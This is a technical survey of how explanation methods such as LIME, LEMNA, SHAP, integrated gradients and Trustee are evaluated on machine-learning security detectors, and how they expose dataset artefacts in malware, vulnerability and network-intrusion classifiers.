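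Warnecke and colleagues found that an explanation could sometimes succeed if at least 5% of the copies were classified in the opposite class. On Drebin+, 97% of malicious apps met this threshold, but only 31% of harmless ones did. (An appendix gives 24.2% for harmless apps, but 31% fits better with the paper's overall finding that 66.3% of apps lacked enough such copies.) This happens because a few features make an app look malicious. Deleting them makes a malicious app look harmless, but deleting features from a harmless app almost never makes it look malicious.

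This is less of a problem than it sounds for an analyst reviewing alarms, because an alarm is a "malicious" verdict, and those were nearly always explainable. It is a serious problem for anyone studying malware that the detector missed, because a black-box method may return no explanation for a "harmless" verdict.

A method is stable if repeated runs on the same input give the same top features. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and LRP involve no randomness, so the overlap between their runs is always 1. The other three delete randomly chosen features, and none reached an overlap of 0.5 on any detector. On DAMD the highest overlap was 0.04, for LIME, so two runs shared about two of their top 50 instructions.

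Efficiency means that producing an explanation doesn't delay the analyst's work. On DAMD, LEMNA took an average of 690 seconds per app and about an hour for the largest. LIME took 0.74 seconds, integrated gradients 0.69 and LRP 0.013. LIME was faster than integrated gradients on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker, but the timings leave out the time spent making the altered copies and running the network on them.

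An explanation method is robust if an adversary can't manipulate the explanation independently of the verdict, for example by changing a file so that the verdict stays the same but the explanation points to different features. Warnecke and colleagues judged that none of the methods was robust, based on published attacks rather than attacks they ran themselves. Most of those attacks were designed for images and would need changes to produce a working program.

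They recommended integrated gradients and LRP for anyone with access to the detector's weights. For everyone else, they recommended LIME, or training a copy of the detector on its outputs and explaining the copy.

### Why LEMNA's ranking changed

Guo and colleagues found that LEMNA was much better than LIME, and two years later Warnecke and colleagues found the reverse. The results differ partly because the two studies tested different tasks. The later study did not include detecting function starts, the task where LEMNA had its best results.

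The tests differed as well. Deleting features shows whether they were necessary for the verdict. LEMNA's other two tests, which move the top features into another input or fill in everything else at random, show whether they were sufficient. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary, as in the example with two suspicious strings, where either string alone triggers the alarm. Warnecke cites work by Wang and colleagues which found that most explanation methods do well on only one of these two properties, so a ranking of methods can change with the test.

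But the PDF experiments can't be reconciled in this way. Both teams used similar sets of files, the same features, the same number of altered copies and the same loose limit on LEMNA's coefficients, and both deleted the top features. Guo and colleagues found LIME no better than choosing features at random. In the later study, LIME scored 0.257, close to the best result of 0.206, and LEMNA scored 0.405. So the main disagreement is about how good LIME is. The later team wrote its own version of LIME, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The penalty may have helped, because fitting 135 coefficients to 500 copies can make the estimates very noisy. A random baseline would have made the comparison easier, but the later study didn't include one.

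Warnecke and colleagues also wrote their own implementation of LEMNA, with three component lines in the mixture. They say this number follows the original paper, but in that paper Guo and colleagues used six and published no results for three. Since changing the number had little effect in the original tests, LEMNA's poor results on code are more likely due to the tight limit on how much neighbouring coefficients can differ.

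A third comparison makes the implementation look even more important. In *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector design, XSEC, against older explanation methods on five security datasets, using published code for the older methods where they could. LEMNA's explanations were sparser than those of integrated gradients on all three datasets where they could run LEMNA. On PDF files, the sparsity scores were 0.970 for LEMNA and 0.904 for integrated gradients, whereas in 2020 they had been 0.727 and 0.858. They report that XSEC consistently beat LIME and SHAP on fidelity, but not that it consistently beat LEMNA. LEMNA was still by far slower than LIME and integrated gradients, taking 2,297 seconds to explain the PDF test set, compared with 194 for LIME and 11 for integrated gradients.

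Running both versions of LEMNA and both versions of LIME on one trained network would settle most of this. Until someone does that, the 2020 result is a good reason to check LEMNA before relying on it.

### Deletion and unnatural inputs

Deleting features from an input can produce something unlike any real program. An Android app that calls sendSMS but never requests permission to send texts makes little sense, and a vector of zeros in the middle of a line of code doesn't stand for any token. The network saw few or no such inputs in training, so its output on them may be arbitrary. If the score drops after a deletion, the deleted features may have mattered, or the network may just be reacting to a strange input.

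Hooker and colleagues, whose work Warnecke summarises, proposed a remedy called remove-and-retrain. It deletes the top-ranked features from the data, trains a new model on what is left and measures how much accuracy is lost. Because the new model was trained on inputs with deletions, the loss can't be due to such inputs being unfamiliar. However, a new model must be trained for every explanation method and every number of deleted features.

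Remove-and-retrain also shifts the experiment from the original detector to a newly trained one. Suppose the two suspicious strings in the earlier example always occur together in malware. If a method names string a and the experimenter deletes it everywhere, the new model can learn to use b and lose no accuracy. The explanation then scores badly even though the original detector did use a. Security data contain many such duplicates, like the four strings that all reflected FakeInstaller's ability to send texts. Remove-and-retrain is good for finding out which information in a dataset is irreplaceable, but someone who has to vouch for a detector already in use needs to know what that detector relies on.

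The same difficulty affects how some explanations are made. SHAP scores a feature by the average change in the model's output when the feature is added to a random subset of the others, so it needs the model's output for inputs with missing features. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) examines the two usual ways of filling in missing features for Windows programs.

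Interventional SHAP fills in the features it leaves out with values from other files picked at random. It might combine one program's header with another's byte statistics, and no real file looks like that. Mohseni and colleagues proved that the mixed files follow a different distribution from real ones whenever the groups of features depend on each other, and showed that they do in three standard malware datasets. They did not measure how much this distorts the scores.

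Conditional SHAP fills the gaps with values that fit the features it has kept. The mixed files are then realistic, but features that the detector ignores can get credit. Suppose a detector uses only a feature B and ignores another feature R. Then the score of R is

φ_R = ½ (E[f | R = r] − E[f])

where E[f] is the detector's average output and E[f | R = r] is its average over files that share this file's value of R. Say half of all files are compressed to hide their contents, B detects this, and the detector outputs 1 for those files and 0 for the rest. If R is an odd section name that appears in exactly the same files, both features get ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. An analyst would conclude that the section name was half the reason for the alarm. Here the deletion test does its job, because removing R leaves the output unchanged and exposes the mistake.

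When m features carry exactly the same information, each gets 1/m of the credit. Mohseni and colleagues tested this by adding exact copies of 20 features to a malware dataset. The total score of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, a loss of 49.5% compared with the predicted 50%, while the detector's accuracy stayed the same. With other numbers of copies, the average loss was about 45% for LightGBM and 38% for XGBoost, both tree-learning programs. Some groups of features lost more than 80% with XGBoost.

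This experiment is less convincing than the proof. The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it explains the results by how the learning programs choose between identical features when building their trees, which happens during training. If the detectors were retrained with the copies included, the new trees may have used the copies, and SHAP's credit to them would be correct. Either way, an analyst should be careful with a low score, since it may only mean that the credit is split among several features.

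### Stable explanations can still be wrong

Any method without randomness passes the stability test, including one that always names the first ten features in the list. Shreekumar and colleagues found an example with XSEC, which learns fixed sets of features during training and builds its explanations from them. When they removed one term from its training objective, the network for detecting phishing websites learned empty sets and gave every feature of every website a score of zero, but its stability was still a perfect 1.0.

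The overlap measure also needs a comparison with chance. Two random selections of ten features from a list of n share 10/n of their members on average. In the 2026 tests on phishing websites, the overlap between runs was 0.56 for LIME, 0.70 for LEMNA and 0.77 for SHAP. These values are much higher than those from 2020, but the dataset has only 38 features, so random selection would already give 0.26. On PDF files, where chance gives 0.07, LIME fell from 0.45 in 2020 to 0.12 and SHAP from 0.41 to 0.17, while LEMNA improved from 0.30 to 0.38. The new results therefore confirm that these methods are unstable.

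A related property is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Bhusal, Alam and colleagues measured this in *Evaluation of explanation methods in security applications*. Plain gradients did worst, at 0.726, compared with 0.249 for LIME and 0.183 for integrated gradients. So although plain gradients give the same explanation every time they are run on one file, they can give quite different explanations for two nearly identical files, which is inconvenient for an analyst comparing variants of one piece of malware.

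None of these measures checks whether an explanation depends on the model at all. Mainstream researchers designed sanity checks for this. As Warnecke describes it, Adebayo and colleagues took a trained network, replaced its weights with random values layer by layer, and computed the explanations again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should differ from the trained network's. With some methods they did not change, even when the whole network was random. Those methods were probably picking up patterns visible in the input without the network. Fan and colleagues took up the idea of sanity checks for Android malware analysis in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020).

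Kindermans and colleagues proposed a similar check. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it out, so that the network's behaviour stayed the same. The explanations should have stayed the same too, but for many methods they changed.

Failing such a check is strong evidence against a method, but passing is much weaker evidence for it, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still point to the wrong features. In a later study, Adebayo and colleagues gave networks a misleading clue to learn from, and many explanation methods sometimes failed to mark the clue as relevant. This kind of experiment comes closer to testing whether an explanation is right, because the experimenters know at least one thing the network should have learned.

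### Scores and expert judgement

Bhusal and colleagues also showed explanations to two security experts, each with ten years of experience. One reviewed explanations for a detector of unusual events in system logs and was surprised that they gave so much weight to a routine message about receiving a block of data. This expert also wanted a measure of confidence in the ranking, which none of the methods provided.

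The other expert looked at a PDF malware detector and would accept only a method that ranked the average position of images in the file first, followed by their maximum and minimum positions. Integrated gradients produced this order. It also had the best scores, including 0.777 for faithfulness, compared with 0.217 for LIME and 0.105 for plain gradients. Although the expert's judgment matched the metrics here, Bhusal and colleagues concluded from their study as a whole that metrics alone are misleading.

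The expert's list reflects knowledge of malware in general, but an explanation has to match the particular detector it describes, so the list shouldn't be treated as the correct answer. Warnecke and colleagues had applied integrated gradients to an earlier detector trained on the same kind of PDF data, and the most important signs of malware were two counts of JavaScript elements. Neither count is in the top ten that integrated gradients gave for the later detector. Both explanations may be right, because the detectors were different networks with similar accuracy. The earlier team had also reduced every count to a 0 or 1, which could easily change what a network learns.

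The choice of metric can also favour a particular method. In the tests by Shreekumar and colleagues, occlusion was the best method at finding features whose removal changes the verdict. Occlusion scores features by removing them and watching the output, so it should do well on a test that does nearly the same thing. Doing well on this test is weak evidence that an analyst would find the explanation useful.

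Both experts asked whether the model or the explanation method had caused the odd results. Research on finding vulnerabilities can help answer this because the location of the vulnerable code is often known. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) evaluates explanations of vulnerability detectors in two steps. It first measures fidelity, then compares the highlighted code with the statements that trigger the vulnerability and the statements that a programmer changed to fix it. If fidelity is low, either the detector or the explanation method could be responsible for a mismatch. If fidelity is high but the explanation still highlights the wrong lines, the mismatch probably comes from the detector, which has found some other way to get the right answer.

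## Finding and repairing what a detector learned by mistake

A detector can be right for a reason that has nothing to do with security. The usual cause is an artefact, a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone collected or prepared the data. If all the harmless files in a dataset come from one company's computers, for example, a model can score well by recognising the company's name. An ordinary test won't expose this, because the test files usually come from the same collection and contain the same artefact.

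Explanations can help researchers find what a detector learned by mistake. Each explanation covers only one verdict, so the researcher explains many verdicts and either groups the explanations or counts which features often rank near the top. Someone who knows the task then judges whether those features are relevant to it. A feature that seems irrelevant only suggests a mistake, because the explanation method may be wrong. To test it, the researcher removes the feature from the data or collects new examples without it, then checks whether the verdicts change. If they do, the researcher repairs the data or the model, retrains, and repeats the test. Few studies complete all of these steps.

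### Suspicious features in four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues concluded that all four of the detectors they rebuilt relied on artefacts, but their evidence is uneven.

For the PDF detector, they took the features that integrated gradients ranked highest and counted how many files of each class contained them. JavaScript appeared in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the harmless ones. Attackers really do use JavaScript in PDF files, so this pattern isn't an artefact, but the network relied on it so heavily that an attacker might escape detection by hiding the scripts. Guo and colleagues had found a similar problem with their own PDF classifier. It missed a malicious file in which extra characters inside the JavaScript had reduced both JavaScript features to zero, and it flagged a harmless file that contained scripts.

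Other highly ranked features are harder to justify, such as the number of boxes in US letter size. One of the top features for malware, the average position of pages in the file, was present in 100% of the files in both classes. This detector receives only a 0 or a 1 for each feature, so a feature that is always 1 can't help it separate the classes. Integrated gradients can still give such a feature credit because it compares the file with a baseline that lacks the feature. So a high rank is not enough to show that a feature is a shortcut, and counting how often the feature occurs in each class is a useful check.

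For the Android malware detector Drebin+, the explanations for harmless apps often included the touchscreen, permission to use the internet, and a setting that lets the user launch the app. Malicious apps often have all three too. Warnecke and colleagues called this combination an artefact, though they admitted that harmlessness is hard to define, so almost any evidence for it will look arbitrary. For VulDeePecker, which finds vulnerabilities in code, the explanations highlighted semicolons, brackets and equals signs.

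They described no artefact for DAMD, the fourth detector. To detect the GoldDream family, DAMD relied on instructions from the part of the program that intercepts text messages and phone calls and records them for an outside server, which is what an analyst would hope to see. They did not change the data to test their suspicions about the other three detectors.

### Measuring the damage

All four members of that team later worked on *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022), which describes ten common pitfalls. The researchers looked for them in 30 papers from the four main security conferences, with two reviewers for each paper.

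| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers fully affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data don't represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Some labels are wrong or change over time | 10% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns artefacts | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% |
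| Inappropriate baseline | Nobody compares the model with simpler methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The score hides failures that matter in use | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | The evaluation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tries the system in realistic conditions | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself | 17% |

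Every paper had three or more of these pitfalls, at least in part. The figure for spurious correlations is probably too low, because the reviewers often couldn't tell whether a model had learned artefacts when the paper included no attempt to explain the model's decisions.

Arp and colleagues then measured the effect of some pitfalls in four fields. Their Android experiment concerns where apps come from. About 80% of the more than 11 million apps in the AndroZoo collection come from the Google Play store, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples harmless apps and malware without checking their origin will therefore get most of the harmless apps from Google Play and most of the malware from other markets.

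To see how much this matters, they combined 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play first with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and then with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. A classifier using Drebin's features found 96.4% of the malware in the first dataset and 84.6% in the second. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because harmless apps made up most of the data. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the store. Some of the drop in detection may also be because malware on Google Play has to get past Google's checks and may be harder to detect with any method.

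The cleanest experiment tested methods that identify programmers by their coding style. The data came from a programming competition in which 204 people solved the same eight problems. Many contestants pasted a personal template, including functions they never used, into every solution. Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code. When they applied it only to the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also cleaned the training files and retrained, the two methods' accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original.

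The 48% drop shows how much the original models depended on the templates, although part of it may be due to the files looking unfamiliar without them. The much smaller loss after retraining shows that the files contained enough other evidence of style for the methods to work as intended. The original data had let them rely on the templates, which was easier.

The evidence against VulDeePecker is less complete. Arp and colleagues read a sample of its training code and noticed that some buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For instance, 115 of 116 buffers with 32 characters were in safe snippets. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten most important tokens in each snippet. The placeholder INT1 was in the top ten for 70.8% of snippets and an opening bracket for 61.1%. They concluded from this that the network relied on combinations of artefacts.

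But the buffer sizes can't explain much of this. The network receives placeholders instead of numbers, so it can't distinguish a buffer of 32 characters from one of 100. The sizes most skewed toward safe or unsafe code are also rare in the dataset of 39,757 snippets. The common size of 100 characters appears in safe code 67.8% of the time, which is close to the overall share of safe snippets, 74%.

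A simpler model gave better evidence that the dataset is too easy. A linear classifier that counted sequences of three tokens found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets at a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. VulDeePecker found 81.8% at the same rate, with 18 times as many parameters. So doing well on this dataset doesn't require following how data moves through a program. The comparison doesn't establish which tokens VulDeePecker used. Arp and colleagues also didn't remove the suspected artefacts and retrain it, though they had done so with the programming templates.

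Arp and colleagues needed no explanation method to find a flaw in a network intrusion dataset. The dataset had been used to test Kitsune, a detector that computes 115 features for each packet and passes them through 13 small neural networks. It included recorded traffic from devices infected by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with a rule that counts packets in a ten-second window and raises an alarm if the count is outside the normal range. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. The attack was easy to detect because traffic changed sharply when it began and the harmless traffic seemed to stop. A quick comparison with a one-feature rule can reveal a flawed dataset before anyone spends time on explanations.

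### Turning a network classifier into a tree

A list of top features shows what matters for an individual verdict, but working out a detector's overall rule can take many such lists. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) introduced Trustee, a tool that approximates the whole model with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no comparisons that a person can follow.

Trustee needs only black-box access to the model and a dataset, normally the training data. It labels the data with the model's predictions and fits a decision tree to a random sample, typically 30%. It tests the tree on a held-out part of the sample and adds the cases where the tree and model disagree to the dataset, so that later samples contain more of them. After about 50 rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity to the model and prunes it to the few branches that handle the most examples.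 It repeats the whole process about ten times and returns the tree that agrees most often with the others. A network expert then has to inspect that tree. Jacobs and colleagues stressed that the tree can show that a model is untrustworthy, but not that it is sound.

One case involves a neural network that distinguishes encrypted virtual private network (VPN) traffic from ordinary traffic. Its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all the network's classifications on the test data with a decision tree of three comparisons, each involving a single byte.

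Jacobs and colleagues had to examine the recordings to understand the bytes, and they found that the tree was separating two recording formats. The ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, which carry the addresses of network cards, and about 90% of the VPN traffic did not, so the fields after the header were at different byte positions. Byte 49, the most important one in the tree, held a protocol number of either 6 or 17 in most VPN recordings, while in ordinary traffic it was part of a network card's address and usually larger than 17.

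They tested this by altering bytes and measuring the network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Bytes altered | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes left the score unchanged, because the network had other shortcuts. If it had followed the tree, it would have misclassified all the VPN traffic. So a tree can match every verdict on a dataset and still mispredict what the network would do on changed inputs. The larger alterations are better evidence that the network depended on recording formats and headers, since the first 64 bytes contain little else. Altering 128 bytes also changes some of the traffic after the headers, so part of the last drop in the score may come from losing legitimate evidence.

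Jacobs and colleagues found the same problem in a classifier for Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back the contents of its memory. The classifier was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, and it detected the attack perfectly in a popular public dataset. Trustee's tree identified Heartbleed by one feature, a very large packet from the server, which is a reasonable sign because the leaked memory makes the response large. When they removed that feature, the total time between the server's packets identified the attack almost as well. The recorded attacker had never closed the connection between messages, so that total was unusually high.

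Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same packet sizes but closed the connection after each leak. The classifier missed all of them, though by the tree's main rule it should have caught them, because the large packets were still there. The classifier must have been using something else as well, most likely the timing. They found the problem because they kept investigating after the first tree and tested their findings with new attacks.

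A third case shows why deleting a bad feature often fails to repair a detector. The nPrint system represents each packet by its individual bits, using 4,480 features, and a model trained on them identified attacks with an F1 score of 0.999. According to Trustee's tree, the most useful bits came from the time-to-live field, a counter that each router on a packet's route lowers by one. Most of the attacks came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64, and one type came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128. The harmless traffic came from inside the network. Jacobs and colleagues removed the field and retrained the model, then repeated this with other suspicious fields until only one small part of the packet header was left. The model still scored 0.990. The dataset contained so many artefacts that the only way to repair the model was to collect different data.

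### Detectors that read raw bytes

A feature is harder to judge when it is only a position in a file. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues, 2019) applied integrated gradients to MalConv, a neural network that reads Windows programs as raw bytes. The baseline was an empty file. A file of zeros was less suitable because MalConv gave it a malware score of 20%.

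Demetrio and colleagues added up how much the bytes in each part of a program contributed to the output of MalConv, a malware detector. The headers, which Windows uses to load the program, contributed more than the sections that hold its code and data. Even the DOS header contributed, though it exists for compatibility with an older operating system. Windows now reads only two values in it, and the rest is much the same in every program. The researchers inferred that MalConv had learned a spurious correlation between the labels and the form of the headers.

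They concluded that MalConv learned nothing meaningful from code and data, which goes beyond what their chart shows. They also reported that the code section had a large effect on the classification. Adding up contributions can hide such an effect because bytes that count toward malware cancel out bytes that count against it, and a long code section can contain many of both.

Not everything outside the code is an artefact. Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, studied a similar network at the security company FireEye. They traced the network's strong responses back to the original files and described them in terms an analyst would recognise. The first layers responded to common instruction sequences and the names of Windows functions, including encryption functions in ransomware. Across the whole network, the important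 features resembled those that experts choose by hand, such as an invalid checksum or the presence of a certificate in a signed program.

A wrong checksum does no damage, but it is a clue to how someone made the file. Whether a detector should use it depends on what the detector is for. It may help to sort a large collection of known files but be of little use against an attacker who can correct it. Arp and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers define the goal before they inspect what the model has learned. Otherwise, they can easily call a feature an artefact just because it is unexpected.

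Coull and Gardner also compared three versions of their network on 16.55 million newer files. The version trained on 7.27 million files had an F1 score of 0.943, and the one trained on 15.62 million scored 0.919. A third version, trained on the larger dataset with dropout, scored only 0.869. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training and is meant to help it generalise. The dropout version's strongest early responses were spread over the whole file and divided almost equally between malware and harmless programs, while those of the version trained on the fewest files clustered near the start of the file and occurred mostly in malware. Coull and Gardner suggested that some bias towards signs of malware may help a detector.

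The comparison between the two datasets is hard to interpret. Malware made up half of the smaller dataset, as in the test set, but a fifth of the larger one. The version trained on the smaller dataset may have done better because its proportion of malware matched the test set's. The result for dropout is more convincing because that version used the same data as the one it was compared with. Even so, a strong response in an early layer shows only that the network detected a pattern there, and later layers may ignore it.

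### Patching individual errors

Guo and colleagues used LEMNA, their method of fitting simple models around one input, to explain why their networks missed some function starts in machine code and reported others that didn't exist.

Some errors occurred because the networks had learned rules that usually work and applied them to exceptions. In one case, the network missed the routine that starts a program, although the routine begins with the distinctive bytes 31 ed 5e. LEMNA traced the error to the bytes 50 fd just before them. These belong to a jump instruction that almost always occurs in the middle of a function, but here it ended a special region of the file. In a false alarm, the misleading byte was the return instruction c3, which often comes just before a new function but here was in the middle of one.

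To patch an error, Guo and colleagues made copies of the misclassified example and, in each copy, put random values in place of the five features that contributed most to the error according to LEMNA. In the case above, the copies keep 31 ed 5e but no longer have 50 fd in front, which should make the network give more weight to the real sign. They made 2 to 15 copies for each error, depending on the classifier and the kind of error, added them to the training data and retrained the network.

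| Classifier | Misses before | Misses after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| PDF malware | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

Both kinds of error fell for every classifier. The number of new examples has to stay small, because adding examples to correct false alarms can cause more misses, and vice versa.

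It is unclear whether Guo and colleagues patched the same errors they counted. They wrote that they made new examples for each miss and each false alarm, and the table counts errors on the test set. They described only a training set and a test set, with no third set for the final count. If they patched test errors, they retrained the networks on close copies of the test examples. This would be data snooping, one of the ten pitfalls, and the lower counts would be weak evidence of how the networks perform on new programs. If they patched training errors, the results are much stronger. Their description fits the first reading better but doesn't rule out the second.

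The experiment also has no control group. A network can make different mistakes after retraining even when the data stay the same, and extra examples with five randomly chosen bytes replaced might have helped too. Without these comparisons, the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from LEMNA's explanations. The experiment could easily fix both problems by patching errors from one set of programs, counting errors on another, and including a version with random replacements.

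This method also can't find most artefacts, because it starts from wrong answers, and an artefact produces right answers as long as the test data contain it. The VPN classifier, for example, had almost no errors to patch.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

To find an artefact, someone has to examine correct verdicts and notice that the reasons for them are wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can do this when they don't know what to look for.

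They worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. To create faulty models, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a new image changed the model's prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal. They could therefore be certain about what the model had learned, which is mostly not possible in the security studies.

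The researchers compared explanations using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1 and values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak resemblance. When a hand X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the explanations from four attribution methods matched the tag fairly well, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81. The explanations were much less useful for the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. The methods also raised false alarms, since their explanations of normal models that ignored the tag still resembled it, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. These false alarms are a good reason to confirm a suspicion by changing the data.

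Images without the signal matter most, since someone who doesn't know about the tag may never pick an image that has one. Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and normal models on such images, and concluded that the methods would not reveal the fault. Their numbers are less clear-cut, because on hand X-rays the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, so the explanations did differ. But a person debugging one model has no normal copy to compare it with, and an explanation can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

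They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Only some participants knew which misleading signals might be present. Among those who did not know, the median rating for the faulty model was 3 with any of three kinds of explanation and 4 with none. The explanations seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Participants rejected it, with a median of 2, only when they knew about the signals and used a method that measures how much the model depends on a concept they name.

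*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies to Adebayo and colleagues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It introduces a score for comparing how well different kinds of methods detect them.

The security studies provide mixed evidence on whether explanations can reveal a problem nobody suspected. In all four of their experiments, Arp and colleagues first found the problem by examining the data. They read code by hand, compared files from the same programmer, counted apps by store and plotted the traffic. Where they used explanations, these supported a suspicion they already had, which is the use that Adebayo and colleagues consider realistic. Jacobs and colleagues have better evidence that explanations can reveal something new, because Trustee's tree led them to the shifted bytes in the VPN recordings. The box sizes in the PDF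 detector were also discovered without anyone looking for them.

Security data may make such discoveries easier because many detectors use named features. A person who reads play.google.com in a list of reasons can recognise the mistake without having expected it, whereas a blurred background in an image has no name to read. Explaining many verdicts from the training data also helps with the problem of choosing the right image, because a model learns an accidental artefact only if it occurs often in that data. This advantage disappears if someone has planted a pattern and kept it out of every file the analyst can examine.

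Adebayo and colleagues tested only images, so their results may not apply to lists of app permissions or network features. But the VPN case resembles their blur more than their tag. Its tree showed three byte positions, but their significance was unclear until someone who knew the recording format worked out why the same position held different data in the two classes.

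## Explaining an alarm to the people who must act on it

Most alarms are false, and an operator often has less than a minute for each one, whereas someone debugging a detector can spend days on a suspicious feature.

Suppose a network produces one million events a day and ten of them are attacks. A detector catches all ten and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the harmless events. That still makes about 1,000 false alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

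10 / (10 + 0.001 × 999,990) ≈ 1%

An analyst who works through all 1,010 alarms in an eight-hour shift has about 28 seconds for each. That is less than six seconds per feature if each explanation lists five features, and well under one second if it lists 45. Computing time is a smaller problem if the method is reasonably fast. At half a second per explanation, a day's alarms take less than ten minutes to explain, but at the 690 seconds LEMNA needed for an average Android app, they would take eight days.

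By this calculation, about 99 in 100 explanations will describe a harmless event, so analysts mostly need help recognising false alarms. If explanations let them dismiss nine out of ten false alarms at a glance, about 100 false alarms would remain, and one in eleven of the remaining alarms would be real. Yet researchers mostly use examples of real attacks to show in their publications that their explanations make sense.

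### Detectors with only one class

Most of the methods described so far explain why a model chose one class over another. Anomaly detectors like Kitsune learn only from normal traffic, so they have no second class to compare against. Kitsune's small networks are autoencoders, which compress an input into fewer numbers and then try to rebuild it. They learn to rebuild normal traffic well, so a large error suggests that the traffic is unusual.

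Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) argued in *DeepAID* that an explanation of an anomaly detector should show how the input deviates from normal data. Methods like LIME and LEMNA don't fit this task well. To include them in a comparison, Han and colleagues had to train a substitute classifier on normal data and artificial anomalies, so the methods explained the substitute rather than the detector.

A simple alternative is to plot the reconstruction error of each feature, much as Rieck and Laskov plotted differences from average traffic in 2009. But an autoencoder can spread the error to features that didn't cause it. Suppose a detector receives the number of requests sent and the number of replies received, which are always equal in normal traffic. An autoencoder that compresses them into one number might reconstruct both as their average. If a device sends many requests and gets no replies,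 the input is (1, 0), the output is (0.5, 0.5), and both features have a squared error of 0.25. The plot would show the same error for both, although changing either one alone would make the traffic look normal.

### DeepAID and the nearest normal input

DeepAID looks for such a change. Given an anomaly x, it searches for a reference x* that the detector would accept as normal and that differs from x as little as possible, in as few features as possible:

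minimise ‖x* − x‖₂ + λ‖x* − x‖₀, where the rebuilding error of x* is below the alarm threshold

The first term is the ordinary distance between the two inputs. The second counts the features that differ, and λ weights that count. The count makes the problem too hard to solve directly, so DeepAID approximates a solution in up to 20 rounds. In each round, it uses the detector's gradients to move x* towards normality, finds the feature whose change helps most, and resets the others to their values in the anomaly. It stops moving x* towards normality once x* is just below the threshold. The explanation is a short list of features with their values in the anomaly and in the reference.

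Han and colleagues tried this on a device infected with Mirai that was scanning its local network. The explanation had five features. In one time window, the device had sent about 100,000 packets, compared with 10,000 in the reference, and the standard deviation of their lengths was 0.1, compared with 10. Many packets of nearly equal length from one device are a typical sign of a scan. However, the expert already knew it was a scan.

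For a detector that reads system logs, the reference is a corrected sequence of messages. In one case, DeepAID replaced "failed to transfer block" with a routine message. In another, it replaced the first message with "receiving block", probably because the log recorded an update to the list of stored blocks with no earlier operation on a block.

Because x* is only just below the threshold, 10,000 packets is roughly the count that would have raised no alarm, given the rest of the input. An analyst can misread it as a typical count for this network. Several references can also be equally good. In the example with requests and replies, DeepAID could lower the requests to 0, which suggests a flood of traffic, or raise the replies to 1, which suggests that nobody is answering. Both explain the detector correctly, but they could lead an analyst to investigate different causes.

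Han and colleagues tested fidelity by replacing the highlighted features with their reference values and counting how many anomalies became normal. When explanations used 10% of the features, DeepAID beat every other method by more than 50%. This test favours DeepAID because DeepAID searches for changes that make an anomaly normal. In the more straightforward speed comparison, DeepAID and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, were at least 100 times faster than the rest.

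The most useful example was a false alarm in which some harmless traffic produced enormous errors in Kitsune. The explanations pointed to covariances and correlation coefficients of around 10²⁸. A correlation coefficient can't be greater than 1, so this had to be a bug. Han and colleagues found that Kitsune's code approximated these values, and they replaced the approximation with an exact calculation. False alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct detections fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. A simple check for impossible values, which apparently nobody had run, would also have found the bug.

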